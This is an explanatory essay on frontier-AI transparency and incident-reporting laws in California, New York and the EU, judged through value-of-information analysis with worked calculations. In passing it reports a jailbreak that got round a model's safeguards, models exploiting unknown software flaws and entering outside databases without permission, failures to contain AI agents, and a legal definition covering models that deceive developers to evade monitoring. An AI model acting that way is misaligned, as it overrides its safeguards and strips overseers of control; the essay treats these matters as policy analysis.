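# Value of information as a justification for transparency and reporting mandates on AI developers

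## What AI reporting mandates require and how they are justified

An information mandate is a legal duty on a company to publish, report or generate information. Regulators have long placed such duties on drug makers, chemical producers and banks. Since 2025 lawmakers have extended them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws usually identify these companies by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (training compute), and sometimes by revenue too.

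In the United States, California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of California's definitions word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes the duties, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way for a company to meet them.

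SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to describe how it manages the risk of catastrophe, follow its own description, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. Neither law sets a safety test that a model must pass or has an official decide whether the model is fit for release. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points to this as a gap in California's rules. Defenders of these laws therefore have to explain what the required documents are for. One answer is that having to produce them makes developers more careful, and the other is that they give government the evidence for a better decision later.

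### Four kinds of duty

Public transparency duties require developers to publish documents about their models. In California and New York, the main document is the frontier AI framework, which describes how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Developers must also publish a shorter transparency report with each new model. They may redact both documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

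Under confidential reporting, developers give information to an agency without publishing it. Both states require large developers to submit summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, which means running a model inside the company, perhaps long before its release to customers. Public-records laws in both states exempt these summaries, so journalists cannot obtain them by request.

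An incident-reporting duty starts only when something happens. California and New York share a definition of the "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report, and it covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without authority, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
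- a model deceives its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed. "Catastrophic risk" is also narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

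Required evaluations differ from other duties because they can create new information. The EU code has the most demanding requirements. Under its safety and security chapter, available online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign commit to "at least state-of-the-art" testing, including open-ended tests meant to find unexpected behaviour. They hand over all the results that bear on the risk, along with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can form their own view. California and New York regulate testing indirectly. A large developer writes its own framework, including how it will assess dangerous capabilities, and the law then requires it to follow that framework, so a developer that promises only modest tests has to run only modest tests.

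### What California, New York and the EU demand

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status, December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties apply since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 for new models, from 2 August 2027 for existing ones |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
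| **Published** | Safety framework; a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| **Reported in confidence** | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, every three months by default | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Framework and full model report, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models |
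| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Who receives it** | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, for some incidents, national authorities |
| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | None in the code; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

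The deadlines for reporting incidents start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, while New York's 72 hours can begin as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The EU's limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The EU also requires a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The two states require much less at the outset: the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved.

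The American fines are also limited. In both states, the attorney general's penalties for a missing document or incident report apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must report incidents, but it faces no fine under those provisions if it doesn't. For a large developer, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, since the category begins at $500 million. The New York office can, however, consider further reporting requirements by rule, without new legislation, and this power could matter more over time.

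The European code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs can show compliance with the AI Act by following the code. Developers that don't sign must still satisfy the Act some other way. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Enforcement begins after a grace period of one year for new models and two years for existing ones, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office's powers began on schedule.

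The number of companies these mandates cover is less settled in Europe than in America. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that estimates suggested hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one.

Illinois goes further than the other two states. Its act of July 2026 is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement does not begin until January 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

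### Two ways to defend the same duty

The first defence of these mandates is direct risk reduction, meaning that a mandate prevents harm by changing what developers do, without further regulation. To publish a safety framework, a company has to write down who decides on a release and what result would stop it, and it may find that it had never settled these questions. Once the framework is public, customers, rivals and the company's own staff can compare it with what the company does, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law. California's legislature had this in mind when it wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care."

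This defence needs two qualifications. According to the same findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and a law should be credited only with care that developers would not have taken anyway. These laws also mix information duties with duties about conduct. California and New York require a large developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it, and signatories of the EU code commit not to proceed with a model unless they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If a company holds back a dangerous model because of that commitment, the benefit should be attributed to the commitment, and to the reporting duty only so far as reporting made the commitment harder to break.

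The second defence, the information justification, is that the mandate is worth its burden because it improves a later public decision, such as whether to require outside audits, set safety standards, change who the law covers, or leave things alone. This is arguably why SB 53 took the form it did. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, partly because the state knew too little. That bill would have required safety testing, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down. In his veto message, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) quoted in its analysis of SB 53, he objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He then convened a group of experts to work out a policy framework. They reported in June 2025, and a month later Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI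 Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments to SB 53 that built on the group's "trust, but verify" approach. The resulting law was narrower than SB 1047 and largely aimed at gathering information.

The statutes show signs of that purpose. The findings in SB 53 include a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks" and the possibility that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller companies' models become dangerous. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the law's definitions still cover the right companies. New York's office will produce a yearly report from January 2028, which must include any changes it recommends to the act.

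Policymakers are already considering decisions of this kind. In September 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on measures including mandatory independent verification and kill switches. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards in November. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) describes a draft bill, proposed by two members of Congress in June, that would write the three states' approach into federal law.

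Supporters often make both arguments at once. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the California, New York and Illinois laws. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and adds that it holds developers to their safety commitments. The first claim is close to an argument from information, and the second is an argument from conduct. They need to be separated because the argument from information depends on a condition that is easy to miss.

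Someone about to buy a house can pay a surveyor $600 to inspect the roof. If she would buy the house whatever the surveyor found, even a thorough survey is worth nothing to her as a guide to the purchase. If a bad report would make her walk away or bargain down the price, the survey's value depends on how likely the roof is to be bad, what a bad roof would cost her, and how reliably the surveyor would notice. A clean report can also be worth paying for, because it might persuade a buyer to go ahead with a house that suits her well when she would otherwise have given up on it. In every case, she needs the report before she signs.

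The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision's outcome from learning something before deciding. Decision analysts can calculate it from the probabilities and the stakes. For an AI law, the decision-maker is a legislature or an agency, and the information is incident reports and test results. If a legislature would pass the same audit bill, or no bill, regardless of what the reports and results show, they have no value of information for that choice, even if they are accurate and every official reads them with interest. Reports that show less danger than lawmakers feared can be valuable because they may prevent a costly, unnecessary rule.

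A house survey can also help a buyer who never reads the report, because a seller who knows a surveyor is coming may mend the roof beforehand. This is direct risk reduction, which depends on what the seller does, whereas the value of information depends on what the buyer does with the report.

The same mandate can succeed as a way to reduce risk directly and fail as a way to inform government, or the reverse. A published framework that no official ever reads may still have led a company to set a limit it would not otherwise have set. A confidential summary of internal risks creates little public pressure, so its value probably depends mostly on what the agency does with it. A mandate does not reduce risk directly if developers would have behaved the same way without it, or if they produce the documents and change nothing else. The information justification fails if officials cannot use the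 reports to tell a dangerous situation from a safe one, if the reports come too late, or if government would not act on them. The two justifications also favour different laws. Drafters who want to change conduct would emphasise publicity and penalties, while those who want to inform a decision would start from that decision and work out what evidence could change it. Anyone who drafts, votes on or reviews such a mandate therefore needs to know which justification is stronger, and under what conditions.

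## Naming the decision the information would change

Anyone who defends an information mandate as a way to improve later policy needs to say who will decide, when, between which options, what they would choose on present evidence, and which finding would change that choice. Saying that reports will "inform policymakers" only vaguely identifies who will decide and leaves out the rest.

In California, Governor Newsom has asked state agencies for recommendations on independent verification of developers' safety claims. Suppose the legislature votes on a bill on this in 2027 and would reject it on present evidence. Members might change their minds if outside testers repeated the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities and found that the published results often understated the danger. California's SB 53 won't produce that finding, because its yearly incident summaries cover things that went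 wrong and it doesn't oblige developers to let anyone repeat their tests. Illinois's compulsory audits might produce it, but they don't begin until January 2028. A legislator can therefore see without any calculation that neither mandate would supply the needed evidence in time for this vote.

### Decisions open to governments

Governments could face at least five kinds of decision about frontier AI. The findings in the last column are illustrative, and a serious proposal would quantify each one.

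| Decision | Who could make it | Main options | A finding that could switch the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensing or control of releases** | Congress, by statute; the Commerce Department, case by case | Free release, release to selected users, prior approval | A new model gives attackers much more help than models already on the market |
| **Mandatory safeguards** | State legislatures, Congress, EU lawmakers | Rely on developers' own frameworks, or set a minimum | Developers that follow their own frameworks still have serious incidents |
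| **Emergency shutdown powers** | Legislatures create them; a governor or agency uses them | No power, power to order a pause, power to order a recall | Developers cannot stop a misbehaving model quickly by themselves |
| **Liability rules** | Legislatures and courts | Ordinary negligence, strict liability, compulsory insurance | Injured people lose good cases because only the developer knows what went wrong |
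| **Compute or revenue thresholds** | Legislatures, or an agency with delegated power | Keep, raise, lower or replace the threshold | Models below the line are as dangerous as models above it |

Thresholds are the easiest case because California has already specified most of the details. The Department of Technology must advise every year on whether the law covers the right companies, and the finding that would matter is a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, give an example of how quickly a threshold can become outdated. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter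 and Bullock conclude that an agency should define "frontier model", since a legislature would have needed a new bill to update the definition. Training cost alone wouldn't settle the decision, though, because a legislator would also want test results showing whether the cheap model was dangerous.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government has already controlled the release of an AI model, and it did so in about a day. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. By the night of 12 June both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

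The information that prompted the decision reached the government almost by accident. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls, which required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national, in the United States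 or abroad, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review.

The decision to suspend access should have depended on whether Fable gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Administration officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed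 "way out of line" with the report.

It is also unclear how much the Amazon report changed officials' decision. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had told officials that it was extending access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond a list they had approved, and officials suspected one of them of ties to China. The company was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied that earlier disputes played any part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. If officials were already looking for a reason to act, almost any report would have led them to do so, and Amazon's had little value as information. It changed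 the decision only if they would otherwise have left Fable alone, and even then the change was not necessarily for the better.

No information mandate supplied any of this, and SB 53 would not have either. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody does not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The duty to report falls on the developer, which in this case thought the problem minor. Even a qualifying report could have come days too late, and it would have gone to a state office. A mandate built for this decision would require a pre-release comparison with models already on sale and send it to the federal officials who can act. Some of that evidence may already have existed. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but Herrera and Nolan, in the fullest account of the episode, don't mention officials consulting those testers on 12 June.

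A similar decision followed within two weeks. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to users the federal government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

### The case for gathering evidence first

Four works have shaped the argument that governments should collect evidence now and regulate later, and they differ in how close they come to naming the decision that evidence would change.

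Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), whom Newsom convened after his veto, describe an "evidence dilemma" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, taking the idea from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for stronger evidence may be unprepared or too late to prevent the harm. They propose "evidence-generating policy": published information about models, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harm after release. They do not want governments to wait for a disaster as proof. They also count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, and point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do.

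They also say that they are not arguing for or against any particular law, which helps explain why they leave most of the blanks empty. They come closest to filling one in with incident reports, which existing agencies could use to act under powers they already have, or to discover that they lack a power they need. They identify a kind of finding that bears on nearly every decision in the table. They call it marginal risk, meaning whether a model adds danger beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines. The dispute over Fable was about marginal risk compared with other AI models.

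*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, applies the same reasoning to SB 53, which it treats as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. It should not count as an independent endorsement, because Singer was also a lead writer of the California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that project, helped to write this one before joining Anthropic. The Carnegie team does get closer to particular decisions. They expect many governments to want assurance about safety testing before they allow a model's release, and they hope that California's experience will give Congress evidence for a federal law. They also note documented cases, since SB 53 passed, of models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. Those cases already provide the evidence for decisions that depend on whether such things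 can happen at all.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that politicians will use missing evidence as a reason to do nothing. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone the ban but is a reason to require the label sooner.

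Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for producing evidence. Governments would set up AI institutes and register frontier models. Developers would document eight things: each model's basic facts and intended behaviour, their own risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, computing power, and shutdown procedures. The authorities would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. The remaining objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the EU fully met nine of the 15 objectives and the US federal government only one, by having an institute.

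Casper and colleagues call these objectives "risk-agnostic", meaning that none depends on a view about which danger is most serious. None depends on a named decision either, but a reader can supply one for most of them. Registration and records of computing power bear on decisions about thresholds, shutdown procedures bear on emergency powers, and the comparison of documents in court bears on liability. Content labels are harder to match to a decision. Casper and colleagues would probably answer that naming a decision is unnecessary because the burden is so light. The worst they expect from a registration rule is some misdirected paperwork. That is a good answer for a registration form, but a weaker one for the independent risk assessments they also recommend, which cost more.

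### What the remaining 5% would have to change

Winter and Bullock make the boldest claim for gathering evidence. They assume that AI may transform society within ten years at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows how. They also assume that a technology with military uses will inevitably need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the capacity for it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation now and spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparing. Their measures include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model evaluations, better security and the hiring of experts. Even with a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted, they write, the other 5% would justify the cost "a thousand times over".

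Suppose a measure costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of success. It breaks even if success is worth $2 billion, and its expected benefit is a thousand times its cost if success is worth $2 trillion. Neither figure is absurd if the stakes are what Winter and Bullock think they are. If a good transition to advanced AI were worth, for illustration, $100 trillion, the measure would break even if success improved the outcome by 0.002%.

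But high stakes do not show that the measure would improve anything, and they raise the value of information only when it can change a choice. The 5% is an assumption rather than an estimate, and it is the chance that several things all happen: an important decision comes up, the measure produces relevant evidence, officials act on it, and their new choice is better than the old one. The calculation also leaves out the chance of doing harm. If a reporting scheme has a 5% chance of preventing a bad decision and a 5% chance of prompting an equally bad one, its expected benefit is zero even before counting its cost, however high the stakes. Winter and Bullock guard against this by limiting their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but whether an information mandate meets that condition is the point in dispute.

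Their essay contains decisions that could fill the 5%. The clearest is whether Congress should pre-empt state AI laws. Winter and Bullock want Congress to wait until it knows which state rules are unnecessarily burdensome, then override those. The decision-maker and the options are clear, and the information needed is something like a record of what each state's rules cost developers and what they achieved. Congress already has a draft bill on pre-emption. Other candidates are how to define a frontier model, whether to require audits, and how to respond if a model suddenly appears to threaten national security. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) suggests that developers might welcome better-prepared regulators if public demand for regulation surges. On that view, evidence would change how government regulates rather than whether it does.

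General capacity can still have value when nobody can name the particular decision. A town buys a fire engine without knowing whose house will burn, but it knows what kind of call to expect, how fast the crew must arrive and what they will do there, and it could estimate how often calls will come. Regulatory capacity deserves credit if we can say the same about the decisions it would serve. A standing team of government testers with access to all the leading models could have checked in June whether Fable's jailbreak revealed anything that rival models would not. The same team could help with a licensing decision one year and a dispute over safeguards the next. Old reports are less versatile because the models they describe soon go out of use.

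So the argument for capacity supports skilled staff and testing more strongly than reporting duties, and a defender of a mandate needs a further reason to apply it there. Winter and Bullock offer one when they argue that agencies learn to handle sensitive information by starting to collect it early. That helps only if the agency that gets the practice is also the one that later decides. They think state governments generally lack the means to handle detailed confidential reports securely, and such reports would be of limited use to an individual state. They therefore support state laws that make developers publish information, but would leave confidential reporting to the federal government. California and New York laws nonetheless send both internal-risk summaries and incident reports to state offices. If Winter and Bullock are right, the information justification is weaker for the confidential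 parts of those laws than for the public ones, unless the states pass what they learn to federal officials or use it for their own decisions, such as where to set a threshold.

### Objections from both sides

People who want stronger regulation object that the search for evidence can go on indefinitely. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who urged Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain for drastic action. They see similar arguments in recent debates about AI, including Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and they propose passing process regulation immediately. But an information mandate can also become a reason for delay, since a legislator who dislikes audits can now say that the state should wait for SB 53's reports.

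Naming in advance the finding that would change the decision is the best protection against this. A legislator who asks for more evidence should be able to say how much would be enough and by when, and one who can't is probably not waiting for evidence. California and New York have set dates for yearly reports but have not said what result would justify a new law. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants government to prepare its response as well. In comments LawAI published after a run of failures to contain AI agents, Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and "well-defined government response capabilities", all in place before the next major incident.

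Sceptics of regulation fear the opposite, that officials who gain the capacity to intervene will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen, but reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies and that collecting reports or hiring experts gives officials little power to abuse. They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list because they thought the government was already misusing such powers against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. Casper and colleagues answer that if reports lead to tougher rules, it will be because the evidence persuaded people, as should happen in a democracy.

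The events of June, two months after Winter and Bullock published, partly support both sides. Officials received one alarming report and took a drastic step on what Bullock told Herrera and Nolan was "very shaky legal ground". But they used existing export-control law and information that no mandate had produced, so keeping government poorly informed would not have restrained them. The danger seems to come less from the reports than from officials' power to act on them without a public standard. Anthropic contested the order but said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

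In June, a Trump administration executive order called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. Officials reportedly completed it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers. As long as it stays secret, nobody outside the process can tell which finding would lead officials to hold a model back, or design a reporting duty that would produce that finding.

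## Calculating what the information is worth

Once officials have named the decision a report would inform, they can calculate the report's value. They need the probability of the danger, the loss from each possible mistake, and the reliability of the report.

A hypothetical regulator is deciding whether to impose a strict rule on a new kind of frontier model. There is a 10% chance that these models pose a serious hazard. If they do, they will cause $60 billion in harm without the rule. The rule would prevent all of that harm, but it would cost $10 billion whether or not the hazard is real. The regulator counts every dollar equally, whoever pays it.

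The 10% is the prior, the probability that the regulator assigns to the hazard before any new evidence arrives. Without the rule, the expected cost is 10% of $60 billion, or $6 billion. With the rule, it is $10 billion. On present evidence, the regulator should therefore not impose the rule. It should impose the rule if the probability of the hazard rises above 16.7%, because the expected loss would then exceed the rule's $10 billion cost. This decision threshold is the cost of the rule divided by the loss it prevents.

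### The value of certainty

Now let the regulator learn the truth before choosing. One time in ten the hazard is real, and the regulator adopts the rule at a cost of $10 billion. The other nine times it does nothing and pays nothing. The expected cost falls from $6 billion to $1 billion, and the $5 billion difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If *a* is the option chosen, θ the true state of the world, *c* the resulting cost and E an average weighted by probability, then:

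EVPI = minₐ E[c(a, θ)] − E[minₐ c(a, θ)]

In the first term, the regulator picks one option for all states, and in the second it picks the option with the lowest loss in each state.

Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) defined the EVPI in terms of utility, which the regulator would maximise, whereas in this example the regulator minimises costs. The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard called the same quantity the value of clairvoyance in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard pointed out that no real source of information can be worth more than a perfect clairvoyant, so the EVPI is a quick first test for an information mandate. If a reporting regime would cost more than $5 billion, this decision cannot justify it, however good the reports are.

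Howard also showed that the size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to the value of removing it. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anything from zero to $1 million, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from zero to $2 million. (Howard gave no currency, so the dollars are illustrative.) Learning the rival bid is worth about $281,000, which is 27 times the value of learning the costs (about $10,400), although the bid is only twice as uncertain. This is because knowing the rival bid lets the company decide whether to win the contract, whereas knowing only its costs does little more than help it avoid a bad bid. Learning both facts is worth about $302,000, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Similarly, the most valuable fact for a regulator is the one that gives it most control over the outcome, which may not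 be the one it knows least about.

### The value of an imperfect report

Real reports don't provide perfect information. Suppose a reporting regime raises an alarm in 70% of cases where the hazard is real (its detection rate) and in 10% of cases where there is no hazard (its false-alarm rate).

Out of 1,000 such situations, the hazard is real in 100, and the regime raises an alarm in 70 of those. In the other 900, it raises 90 false alarms. So 70 of the 160 alarms are true, and an alarm raises the probability of the hazard from 10% to about 44%, which is called the posterior. In the 840 situations with no alarm, the regime has missed 30 real hazards, so the posterior is 3.6%. Since the decision threshold is 16.7%, the regulator should adopt the rule after an alarm and do nothing otherwise.

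| Approach | Cost if the hazard is real | Cost if there is no hazard | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $60 billion | $0 | $6 billion |
| Strict rule | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Learn the truth, then choose | $10 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| Adopt the rule only after an alarm | $25 billion on average | $1 billion on average | $3.4 billion |

Acting on the reports costs $3.4 billion on average, $2.6 billion less than the best choice without them. This saving is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). If *z* is the signal that the regulator receives, then:

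EVSI = minₐ E[c(a, θ)] − E[minₐ E[c(a, θ) | z]]

Before any report arrives, the regulator works out what it would do after each possible signal, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each signal is. Raiffa and Schlaifer called this "preposterior" analysis. They subtracted the cost of getting the information to find its net gain. If the information were worth $2.6 billion and the regime cost government and developers $500 million in total, the net gain would be $2.1 billion.

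In *The Last Expectation*, Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026) study the same kind of choice in engineering, between doing nothing and taking an action that removes a risk completely. They give a second formula that produces the same answer and shows more clearly where the value comes from. After an alarm, doing nothing has an expected cost of $26.25 billion and the rule costs $10 billion, so the alarm saves $16.25 billion. When there is no alarm, the regulator does what it would have done anyway and saves nothing. Alarms come 16% of the time, so the information is worth 16% of $16.25 billion, or $2.6 billion.

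Even after an alarm, the probability that the hazard is present is only 44%. A legislator who insisted that a danger be "more likely than not" before voting for the rule would still reject it, so the reports would be worth nothing. The right standard of proof depends on how much harm each mistake does, and here a missed hazard does far more harm than an unnecessary rule. Raiffa and Schlaifer similarly complained that statisticians regarded conventional cut-offs such as 5% with "superstitious awe".

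### Informative reports that are worth nothing

If the regime detected only 15% of real hazards, with the same 10% rate of false alarms, an alarm would raise the probability of the hazard from 10% to 14.3%. That is still below the 16.7% threshold, so the regulator would do nothing with or without an alarm, and the EVSI would be zero.

When the best choice without reports is no rule, a short formula covers every version of this example. With *p* for the prior, *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate, *L* for the loss and *C* for the cost of the rule:

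EVSI = p × d × (L − C) − (1 − p) × f × C, or zero if this is negative

The first part is the gain from catching real hazards, and the second is the cost of regulating harmless models by mistake. With 10% false alarms, the regime has value only if it detects more than 18% of real hazards. Each percentage point of detection adds $50 million. Each point of false alarms subtracts $90 million, because harmless cases are nine times as common as dangerous ones. At a false-alarm rate of about 39%, even the regime with 70% detection is worth nothing.

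Defining reportable incidents more broadly can make a reporting regime less valuable, even if it catches more hazards. If a broader definition raised detection from 70% to 80% but also raised false alarms from 10% to 20%, the regime's value would fall from $2.6 billion to $2.2 billion.

### Why free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker

The regime with 15% detection is worth zero rather than less than zero because the regulator can ignore its alarms. If the regulator adopted the rule after every alarm, it would do $150 million worse on average than if it had never seen the reports. A law that made the rule take effect automatically after an alarm would have the same result.

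The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the proof. Someone who looks can pick the best option for each possible result, instead of one option for all of them. She can still pick the option she would have chosen without looking, so her best choice is at least as good for each result, and therefore on average. Looking is strictly better on average only if at least one result would lead her to choose differently.

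In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. If each state has whichever tax regime gives its residents the highest total income, national income can't be lower than under the best single national regime, since every state could have used that regime.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved this result before Good did, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

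The proof needs several assumptions, which Ahmed and Salow set out:

- Looking costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunities.
- Looking does not affect the events that determine how well each option turns out.
- The decision-maker chooses the option with the best expected result.
- She revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the method used above to get from 10% to 44%.

They argue that even these are not quite enough. In their counterexample, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A quick glance narrows its position to the true number and the two on either side. A gambler can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or the same for even. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so she bets on even and loses. If the number is even, she bets on odd and loses again. She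 can predict all this, so she should refuse to look, even though looking is free.

The example works only if she cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance gave her, and philosophers dispute whether that is possible. This uncertainty about the evidence is probably a smaller problem for a written report with fixed categories than for a vague impression that a company's models are getting riskier. Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing "look before you leap" with "make your act depend on the answer to a question", which is close to naming in advance the finding that would change a decision.

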